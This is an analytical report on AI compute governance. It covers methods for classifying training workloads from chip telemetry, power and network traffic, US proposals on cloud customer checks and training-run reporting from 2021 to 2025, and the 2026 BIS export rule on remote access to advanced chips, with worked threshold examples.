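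Heim and colleagues outline how a provider could use these differences. It would first exclude customers whose clusters are too small to train a leading model, which removes almost everyone. It would then record how known jobs behave on each type of large cluster and use the recordings to set simple limits or train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into categories. Customers would declare what they plan to do, and the provider would follow up if the classifier's result was uncertain or disagreed with the declaration. A cheaper alternative is to check the declared use against the customer's line of business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low.

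In the best result available in 2024, classifiers distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using data from a university computing cluster. Heim and colleagues warned that the researchers in this field had mostly generated the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question how to classify jobs reliably while protecting customers' privacy.

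Newer tests come closer to what a provider would need. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, without measurably slowing the customer's job. They made 1,404 recordings on nine chip models, covering training, inference and other work such as scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest unfamiliar jobs when they were deliberately disguised.

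A false-alarm rate of 3% is still a problem if few customers are training models. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 clusters and 20 of them are training a model. The classifier would probably flag all 20, but it would also flag about 30 of the others, so most of the flags would be wrong. The provider could require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but it would then miss some training. Repeating the check may not help much, because a scientific job that resembles training one day will probably still resemble it the next. The classifier is better used to decide which customers to question before the provider reports anything to a regulator.

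Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time. Evidence from much larger clusters comes from the cloud industry. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault-finding tool that Huawei Cloud researchers helped to build for a training platform with tens of thousands of chips. The platform's operator knows which machines each customer has rented, but not which of them are working on the same job. The tool uses records of which chips sent data to which others, when and how much, but not the content of the data. If two chips exchange data, the tool puts them in the same job. Chips inside one machine can communicate without using the network between machines, so the tool fills in those connections from a map of the cluster. It then finds the burst of traffic that ends each training step and reconstructs the job's timeline.

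Jiang and colleagues report that their tool identified jobs, and how each job divided its work among chips, with 100% accuracy from one minute of network records. This would help with compute accounting, because a provider could calculate the total compute for each run as well as for each customer. But all the platform's users were training models, so the result doesn't show whether the tool can distinguish training from other work. The developers also assessed the tool's accuracy themselves.

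Researchers have also tried to identify training from electrical power alone. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100, and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when power draw briefly dips because the chip is mostly moving data in and out of memory.

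Fitting a probe to every chip would be impractical, but one meter for a whole site might be enough. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training in a data centre's total power draw. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator didn't try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate and only two meter readings a second. Because the method detects the rhythm rather than training itself, other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

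Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers classification ready to use where customers cooperate. In April 2026 he noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since provided one, but it comes from simulation, which is weak support for a report that could cut off a customer's access to chips.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

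Developers increasingly follow the first long training run with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a set of tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, is inference because the model runs forwards to produce text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, finds that generating rollouts takes up most of the time and updating the weights takes much less.

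AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, according to the Joint Research Centre. A provider that sorted this work into training and inference would classify more than 99% of it as inference. The Centre argues that the self-play should count as training, because the games were useful mainly for improving that particular version of the program. If a reporting rule followed this view, a provider could correctly separate the two kinds of activity and still miss nearly all of the computing that counts towards the threshold.

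The recent experiments don't show how well classifiers handle such a job. Rahman and Tajdari break down their 867 training recordings by type, and reinforcement learning isn't listed. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure each five-second recording of training included at least one complete weight update. In reinforcement learning, the model may generate text for minutes between updates, so a five-second sample could easily miss them. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training runs that complete a step about once a second, which is also a poor match for reinforcement learning.

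Developers can also assign text generation and weight updates to different chips. *FlowMesh* breaks a job into small tasks and sends each to the machines that suit it best, so some chips might generate text and never update a weight. Each of these chips, viewed alone, would resemble one running a public chatbot.

A provider that watched network traffic across the whole cluster for a day might recognise reinforcement learning where a quick look at single chips would fail. Chips that generate rollouts need recent versions of the model, so the training chips have to keep sending them new weights. Most of the text they generate should also stay inside the cluster, whereas a chatbot service sends its answers to outside users. None of the experiments described here tested this approach, and models that browse the web during training would make the pattern less clear. Until someone tests it, reporting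 a customer's total computing is safer than trying to separate training from inference.

### How the rental contract changes the view

What the provider can see also depends on what it has agreed to supply.

| Arrangement | Amount of computing | Activity inside the machines | Code, data and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental by the hour | Chips and hours for each rental | Often visible through counters | Not normally visible |
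| Lease of a whole cluster | Capacity and length of lease; actual use only from power and network data | May be hidden if the customer controls all the software | Not normally visible |
| Managed service | Chips and hours, sometimes for each job | Usually visible | Partly visible in some services |
| Confidential computing | Chips and hours | Partly visible | Hidden by the hardware |

A customer that leases a whole cluster usually pays the same amount however busy the chips are, so the invoice does not show how much they were used. If the customer also installs its own operating system, it controls the software that reads the chips' counters. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls this software could invent readings or replay old ones. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, notes that current chips offer only limited measurements an outsider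 can trust, and tests timing and memory behaviour as a substitute.

When a customer leases a whole cluster, the provider may still run the power supply and the network switches, so methods that use power and traffic matter most. This is unfortunate because the largest developers are the most likely to lease whole clusters, and methods that use counters have better evidence behind them than methods that use a building's power.

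Managed services differ in how much of a customer's work the provider can see. Some, such as Amazon SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI, let customers rent clusters for training while keeping the details of each job from the provider, according to Jiang and colleagues. In others, the provider runs the training software itself. If a customer uploads a few thousand documents and asks the provider to adapt an existing model to them, the provider's systems handle both the documents and the model, and can count the operations directly. Heim and colleagues leave out services that only let customers use a finished model, because those customers don't control the computing closely enough to train their own.

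Confidential computing puts the customer's work in a protected area of the chip, so even the provider's software can't read it. The H100 supports this, as do recent processors from AMD and Intel. The provider can still count the chips and hours used, and can measure power use and the volume of network traffic. Compute accounting therefore works much as before. Some kinds of workload classification may also still work, although the provider could lose access to some of the counters inside the machine.

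The same hardware could also let a customer prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest. The chip would produce a signed statement, for example that the customer ran a certain safety test or kept a certain dataset out of the training, and the provider or a regulator could check the signature. This would give officials facts that billing records and power meters can't. But Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on proofs about training than on proofs about finished models. A provider also couldn't use the method on a customer who refused to take part.

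## US proposals for cloud customer checks and training-run reports, 2021 to 2025

A cloud provider's records stay with the provider unless a law, court order or contract requires it to share them. Between 2021 and 2025, US officials, researchers and legislators drafted several requirements to check cloud customers and report large training runs. These general requirements were separate from export licensing, which determines whether a particular buyer may have a particular chip. Only a mandatory survey of AI companies in early 2024 took effect.

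### From hackers to AI developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It responded to foreign hackers who rented servers from US companies, launched attacks from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could obtain records by legal process. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not know who their customers were. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. Exempting rentals below a minimum size would have made little sense, since an attacker may need only a few ordinary servers.

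In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested building an AI scheme on this order. Providers would run light checks on all their infrastructure customers and thorough checks on the few who used as much computing as GPT-4's training, which cost an estimated $50 million. The scheme was aimed at cloud providers, but they were open to adding companies that sell AI hardware or use it in-house, which they thought would probably need a new order.

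For the thorough check, the provider would collect the customer's registration papers and the names of its directors and board members. It would also record the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The customer would have to explain what the computing was for and, if it planned to sublet any, to whom. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

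The provider would keep a record of each sale or refusal above the threshold, but report only customers who matched the government's high-risk profile. An established US developer training a typical leading model might therefore never appear in a report. The threshold could also catch customers whose final training runs were well below it. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as its final training run, because developers experiment along the way, and the provider bills for all of it.

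President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to propose rules making US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large AI models (Code of Federal Regulations, *EO 14110*). In January 2024, Commerce published a single proposed rule covering both these reports and the customer checks from Order 13984 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024).

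### One foreign customer under the January 2024 proposal

Suppose a Brazilian AI company wants to rent 110,000 H100s from a US cloud provider. Its founder owns 60% of the shares, an investor in Portugal owns 30%, and ten employees own 1% each.

The provider would first collect each customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, network addresses, and means and source of payment. It would need these details from American customers too, to work out who is foreign, but it would have to verify only the foreign customers. Commerce left out national identity numbers after public comments convinced it that checking them would be too much work for little gain.

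For beneficial owners, the proposal used the same 25% threshold as Egan and Heim, so the provider would have to identify and verify both the founder and the Portuguese investor. It could ignore the employees unless one of them exercised "substantial control", a phrase on which Commerce asked for comments. In theory, investors could easily evade the threshold. Five who each held 20% and secretly acted together would all stay below it, and the provider would have to discover their arrangement for itself.

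Under Commerce's proposal, each provider would write its own customer identification programme, suited to its services and risks, and could verify identities using documents, other evidence or both. The programme would have to let the provider form a "reasonable belief" about the true identity of each customer and owner. It would also have to explain what the provider would do if verification failed, such as refusing the account or watching it more closely. Commerce had not decided whether a customer could start using the service before the provider finished checking. The provider would keep its records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, but would not routinely send them to the government.

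If the Brazilian company rented through a reseller in Singapore instead, the reseller would have to run the same checks. A US provider could work only with foreign resellers that had an adequate programme, and would have to give Commerce a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. A provider that received evidence that a reseller wasn't carrying out its checks would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The provider's own foreign subsidiaries did not count as US providers, so a customer who signed with one might fall outside the rule unless the subsidiary qualified as a reseller.

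The number of chips makes no difference to the requirements described so far, but it matters for the training report. A provider would owe this report once it knew that a foreign customer could use its service to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid this duty by not asking questions. The provider would not have to judge how good the model was at hacking, because Commerce planned to publish technical conditions for that purpose, and Order 14110 supplied temporary ones. These covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and that the customer trained on a cluster in a single data centre, with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second and network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

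The Brazilian company's 110,000 H100s have a peak speed of about 1.09 × 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, they would pass 10^26 operations in about 27 days, so a month-long run would meet both conditions. A developer could have avoided the report by training more slowly on 25,000 chips, because that cluster has a quarter of the required speed.

The provider would have 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from when it learned that the transaction was reportable. The report would give the customer's identifying details, the existence of the training run, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and some information on training and security practices. The provider would have to ask the customer for much of this, since it can't see inside the job. Customers usually negotiate orders of this size in advance, so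 Commerce could well receive the report before training began.

Each year, the provider would certify that it had reviewed its identification programme and updated it for new services and threats. It would also tell Commerce how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer and how it had resolved each case. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties.

A provider could apply for an exemption by showing that its security practices were good enough to deter abuse. Commerce could exempt the whole provider, one type of account, or one foreign reseller. The exemption covered only the duty to identify customers, so an exempt provider would apparently still have had to report training runs, possibly under a customer name that nobody had verified.

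The rule would have covered much more than AI. Its definition of IaaS included free trials, proxy services and the networks that deliver web pages. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which do not resell cloud services.

### Quarterly notices from developers and cluster owners

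Order 14110 also told Commerce to collect information directly from companies that train very large models or own very large clusters. BIS sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. By September it had received the first answers from major developers and compute providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. BIS then proposed regular reporting in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The proposed rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries that matter for national defence, whereas the January proposal for cloud customer checks relied on emergency powers.

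Under the September proposal, a US company would email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above a set speed, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions about the company's training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find dangerous abilities or make the model misbehave. The company would have 30 days to answer, and 14 days to correct any incomplete answer. A company that had filed a notice and then had nothing more to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

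A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. That could give BIS six months' warning of a training run, far more than a cloud provider could give by tracking chip-hours as they accumulate. But the warning depends on the developer planning ahead. A developer that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May, using 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, would pass 10^26 operations by the end of May and would not have to notify BIS until 15 July.

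BIS kept the main thresholds from Order 14110 but changed some of the conditions around them.

| Condition | Order 14110 (2023) | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Peak speed of cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without the speed-up from skipping zeros |
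| Network links | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |

The higher network speed requirement would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the single-site condition would have added others. Suppose a company puts 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres and connects the sites with fast links. Neither site alone reaches 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the company would have had no cluster to report under the order. The two sites together reach it, so the September proposal could have covered them. BIS did not explain why it changed either condition.

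It also did not specify the number format. A single site with 60,000 H100s would exceed the threshold at the chip's 8-bit speed. Companies near the threshold would have needed BIS to tell them which format to use.

In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule as a duty for the leading AI developers and cloud providers. A cloud provider's duty to report, however, depended on its computing cluster rather than its customers. The provider of the 110,000 H100s would have had to report acquiring them, but the rule did not expressly require it to name the Brazilian company, though BIS could have asked. The Brazilian company would not have had to report, because the rule covered only US citizens and residents, companies organised under US law, and people located in the United States.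 BIS would have needed the January proposal to learn about foreign customers and the September one to learn about American developers.

A company that leased a whole cluster might also have been unsure whether to report it, because the rule applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster but did not define possession. The owner and the tenant could both have reported the cluster, or each could have left it to the other.

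BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and that the reports would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. The number of companies would probably have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025, each of the five developers it covered was running the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100s, at least six times the cluster threshold, although not all in one cluster.

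### What the critics said

Commerce received 21 comments after first asking for views on Order 13984 in September 2021. Some doubted that customer checks would work at all, because capable hackers know how to get around them. Commerce did not answer this directly, but it let providers adapt their checks to the risks they faced. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the goal of the 2024 version but similarly expected the measures to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

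Evasion of identity checks is a serious problem for a rule against cyberattacks, because an attacker who needs a few servers for a few days can use stolen identity documents or break into a real customer's account. It is much less of a problem for training runs. A customer that orders 110,000 chips will be one of the provider's largest accounts for months, so a false identity is hard to keep up, although the customer's real owner could still be hidden. Identity checks are therefore more useful for the small group that Egan and Heim had in mind than for the huge number of ordinary accounts covered by the January proposal.

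The training threshold drew a different criticism. *Cloud Wars* (Blue and Shankar, 2024) called it an arbitrary sign of malicious activity and argued that Order 14110 overlooked malicious alternatives to the cloud. The first point is fair. A training run of 10^26 operations shows that a customer has a great deal of money but is little evidence of its intentions, and a criminal who wants help writing fraudulent emails can use a much smaller model. The threshold makes more sense in the September proposal, where BIS wanted to know who was building the largest models, whether or not they had done anything wrong. Order 14110 had placed the reports on foreign customers under an existing emergency about cyberattacks, and the size of a training run is a poor sign that a customer is planning one.

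Commerce accepted some of the other comments. Several commenters argued that covering US providers' foreign subsidiaries would go beyond Order 13984, and Commerce left the subsidiaries out. Others asked to follow a set of best practices instead of bearing the cost of the checks, and Commerce based the exemption on that idea. Some had opposed any exemption, arguing that it would weaken the order. Commenters also warned of conflicts with European and Californian privacy law and of customers moving to foreign clouds.

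### A California clause and a Senate bill

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that included its own version of customer checks. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The checks applied to companies operating clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and network links of over 100 Gbit/s, the same figures as in Order 14110. If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the company would have to establish the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train one.

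SB 1047 differed from the federal proposals in three ways. It applied to American customers as well as foreign ones. It required operators to keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request, rather than file regular reports. It also required operators to be able to promptly shut down all the computing a customer was using to train or run models. Of the duties proposed in these years, this shutdown requirement came closest to making cloud providers enforcers as well as record keepers.

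Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. He thought this focus could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. California's next major AI safety law, SB 53 of 2025, places duties on developers and has no equivalent of the cluster clause.

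In December 2024, US Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee the most advanced models. The bill grew out of a framework that Romney and three other senators published that April. They proposed that companies selling or renting large amounts of AI hardware report large purchases or large use to the government and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. A law would have given these duties a firmer basis than an executive order, which the next president can withdraw. But the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

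### After the revocation of Order 14110

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Commerce was no longer instructed to require training-run reports from cloud providers or quarterly notices from developers. The revocation did not by itself remove BIS's power to survey industry, which came from the Defense Production Act and an older order delegating the Act's powers. BIS could therefore in principle have continued with the September proposal, but there is no sign that it did. The legislation database AGORA's entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the proposal as not finalised, but relies on a copy from November 2024.

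Order 13984 appears to be still in force. Trump had signed it, and the orders he revoked in January 2025 were Biden's. A presidential message to Congress that month, printed as *House Document 119-13*, still cited it as part of the continuing emergency over cyberattacks. Commerce could therefore finalise the part of the January 2024 proposal on checking foreign customers, even without the training reports. It does not seem to have done so. In February 2026, an automated tracker of Federal Register documents showed no final rule matching the proposal. This is weak evidence because such trackers can miss a match, but there is no other sign of a final rule.

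More than five years after Order 13984, US cloud providers appear to have no general duty to verify foreign customers or report their training runs. The duties BIS introduced in 2026 came through export controls instead.

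## The US rules on rented computing power in 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese company needed a US licence to buy advanced AI chips, but it could often rent them without one. If a data centre operator in Malaysia owned 5,000 H100s and rented them to a customer in Beijing, the chips stayed in Malaysia, and it was unclear whether this counted as an export to China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that companies from China rented computing power abroad, including in Southeast Asia.

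On 19 November 2026, BIS published "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule sets conditions for supplying chips to data centres abroad, adds licence requirements for certain countries, and tightens the controls on foundries and packaging companies. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's January 2025 plan for licensing chip exports worldwide, which BIS had already said it would not enforce.

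The rule is aimed at restricted-country companies, meaning companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 is the US list of 22 countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### One data centre in Osaka

Suppose a data-centre operator in Osaka orders 5,000 H100s from a US server maker and will rent 500 of them to a Singapore software company with a parent in Beijing. The new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) requires the server maker to get a licence if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to restricted-country companies. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so 500 of them total about 7.9 million, and the server maker doesn't need a licence under this section.

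Then a Hong Kong video company signs up for another 300 chips. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting restricted-country companies' access at a data centre, which suggests that it adds their chips together. The total is now 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, so the server maker needs a licence. Because the requirement depends on what the data centre does, it appears to cover all 5,000 chips, including the 4,200 that other customers will use.

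The operator could try moving the Hong Kong customer to its second site, in Fukuoka, but the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as sites whose network connections let them operate as a single pool of computing power. If Osaka and Fukuoka share workloads, the total is still 800 chips.

According to Holland & Knight, the rule also extends to a customer outside the restricted countries that trains AI models for a restricted-country company, helps to train them or supplies them to one. A fairly clear case would be a Japanese AI developer that rents 700 of the Osaka chips to train a model for a company in Shenzhen. Supplying models is much harder to deal with, since a developer may have thousands of business customers and only a few in China. The server maker would have to find out about those customers and then decide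 how much of the developer's capacity to count.

The server maker must obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to provide it. This includes whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the centre's customers. The requirement is broader than the licence test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. For example, a Japanese start-up with a large investor in Shanghai might not be a restricted-country company under the licence test, but the information could still have to include the investor.

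The Osaka operator might refuse to answer because its customer contracts are confidential. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale both write that BIS will then presume that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the refusal as a red flag, which the server maker must resolve before going ahead. A red flag sounds easier to overcome than a presumption of knowledge, perhaps with evidence from another source. On either account, the server maker would take a serious risk by shipping the chips without an answer.

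BIS's earlier case against Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, suggests how the agency shows that a seller knew who its customer was. Cadence sold to a Chinese military university through a customer called Central South CAD Center. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, some of the equipment was on the university's campus, and the customer and the university shared staff. Cadence admitted the violations, and BIS fined it $95 million in July 2025. Fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid that maximum in February 2026, about $252 million for goods worth roughly $126 million.

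If the server maker ships without a licence because the centre is below the threshold, it must warn the operator that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's permission. If the Hong Kong company does not sign its contract until 2028, for example, the operator will need a licence even though the chips do not move, because BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)". According to WilmerHale, this responsibility applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, and US-owned data centres abroad are not exempt.

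Operators that already serve restricted-country companies have less time. A centre that provides them with "significant" computing power and wants to continue must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by 17 February 2027. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant", although BIS seems to mean the 12-million threshold, and does not identify the prohibition that would make continued service illegal without a licence. An operator renting 760 chips to a Chinese customer could reasonably reduce the contract by a few chips instead of applying.

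Buying servers from a non-US company would not help the Osaka operator much. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. The new rule removes that exemption for products containing the controlled chips when a seller has reason to know that they will be put to the restricted use.

### An exception for recommendation systems

The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as videos on a social media app. If the Hong Kong video company used its 300 chips only to choose what its viewers see next, those chips would not trigger the licence requirement, as long as the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS online.

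The exception ends as soon as the system generates anything new. The Hong Kong company would lose it if it also used the chips to write captions for the videos. This condition is difficult to check, because the data centre normally cannot see the customer's code and data, and the server maker is even further removed from the customer. Billing records would look the same with or without the captions, so the exporter's report will depend largely on what the customer has told the data centre.

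### How much work 758 chips can do

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,830 gives about 758 H100s. The H200 has the same score, so the number is the same, while a chip 2.3 times as fast, such as Google's TPUv7, would reach the threshold with about 330. Running 758 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation gives

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about one forty-third of 10^26 FLOP, the size of training run that the 2024 US proposals would have covered. A customer with 758 H100s would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

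The 2024 proposals also set a cluster speed threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which is more than 130 times the threshold in the new rule. WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a low-volume order.

A threshold this low suits an attempt to limit all substantial use by certain companies, but it makes little sense for finding the largest training runs. With a few hundred chips, a company can answer a large number of users' questions, run experiments or train a smaller model. The European Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. Training it would take about 20 days on 758 chips.

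As the law firms describe it, the test is based on how much computing capacity a customer can access, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for one day, or 19,200 chip-hours, would exceed the threshold, while one that rented 700 for a year, or more than 6 million chip-hours, would stay below it.

A company could also rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected data centres. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, the 3,500 chips could perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but no single centre would exceed the threshold. Training one large model across the five centres would be difficult, but serving a finished model to users is much easier to divide. A company could therefore stay under the threshold more easily for inference than for training.

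### An older control with a different test

Section 744.24 works alongside an older control in section 744.23, which since November 2023 has required a licence for advanced chips going to companies from restricted countries, even if they operate elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote parts of these regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. A GAO decision added to the confusion, although GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything, as Holland & Knight (2026) explained in June.

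BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the 2023 licence requirement remained in full force, including for a Chinese company's subsidiaries in other countries. However, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using their chips because of the guidance.

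The guidance dealt with chips that a restricted-country company received. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS said that the 2023 control also covers exports made on such a company's behalf, for example when the company is the direct or indirect purchaser, or when it rents more than half of a data centre's computing power.

A data centre can therefore stay within the new limit and still have a problem under the old one. The table assumes that each centre rents chips to only one company from a restricted country.

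| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the company | Share of the centre | Aggregate TPP rented | Control that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 6.3 million | Neither |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Section 744.23 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 15.8 million | Section 744.24 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 23.7 million | Both |

The older control is better suited to a data centre built mainly for one Chinese customer, while the new one covers a large Chinese customer of a much larger cloud. BIS maintains that the 2023 control has always had this broader meaning and tells companies that have violated it to disclose this voluntarily, though some may have believed they were following the law.

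### Chips for Southeast Asia, Brazil and the UAE

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers these countries to have an unusually high risk of diversion, in which controlled chips are passed to someone not allowed to have them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Commerce has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

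If the Osaka data centre were in Johor, Malaysia, the server maker would need a licence even if every customer were Malaysian. But if the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, the server maker could ship without this licence as long as it sent BIS detailed monthly reports on the products. The limit on renting to restricted-country companies would still apply, so an American cloud company in Johor could import 5,000 H100s without a licence and later need one because it had rented 800 of them to a customer in Beijing.

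Law firms disagree on whether the destination requirement also covers the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight says it does, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved companies or bodies. WilmerHale, A&O Shearman and the National Law Review list only the other five countries.

An earlier change to the UAE's status probably explains the difference. The UAE used to belong to Country Group D:4, whose members already needed licences for these chips. In July 2026, BIS announced that it was moving the UAE to a more favoured group and letting its government and "certain companies" receive advanced chips there without a licence. If BIS kept the old licence requirement for all other buyers in the UAE, Holland & Knight could correctly include the UAE while the other firms listed only the countries that had not needed licences before. A supplier should therefore check that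 a UAE buyer is on the approved list before shipping. The data-centre control applies in the UAE either way, because it covers the whole world.

Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, has attracted attention over possible diversion. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, says the US government has reportedly wanted to add it to an export blacklist. This second-hand report doesn't establish that Megaspeed broke any rule.

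Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country would require data centres to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to the same outlet. Officials could learn more by comparing the two figures. If a data centre reported importing 10,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 4,000, officials would have reason to ask whether the rest had not been installed or had left the country. The comparison would be rough, since power use also depends on how busy the chips are. Neither figure would show who was renting the chips, and the disclosures would presumably go to Malaysia's government, so BIS would have to request them.

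### What BIS receives

The November rule requires companies to collect far more information than they must send to the government. The table also includes a separate January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

| Information | Who collects it | How it reaches BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sent to US-owned recipients in the five countries | Supplier | Monthly report |
| Computing power provided only for recommender systems | Exporter | Online report |
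| Rentals to restricted-country companies above the threshold | Supplier or data centre | Licence application |
| Certain remote users of H200s sold to China | Exporter | List supplied to BIS |
| Customer checks at foreign data centres | Data centre, then supplier | Only if BIS asks the supplier |
| A company's own past violations | The company | Voluntary disclosure, unless BIS finds out another way |

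The monthly reports show where chips went but not who later rented them. Records of the checks on a data centre's customers would be more useful for enforcing the rule, but they stay in the supplier's files and may contain little detail. The supplier has to find out whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers, and the data centre might try to satisfy the supplier with a written assurance instead of a list of names. BIS can ask for the file, but it first has to know which supplier to ask. A centre that bought chips from three server makers may have given each a different answer at a different time.

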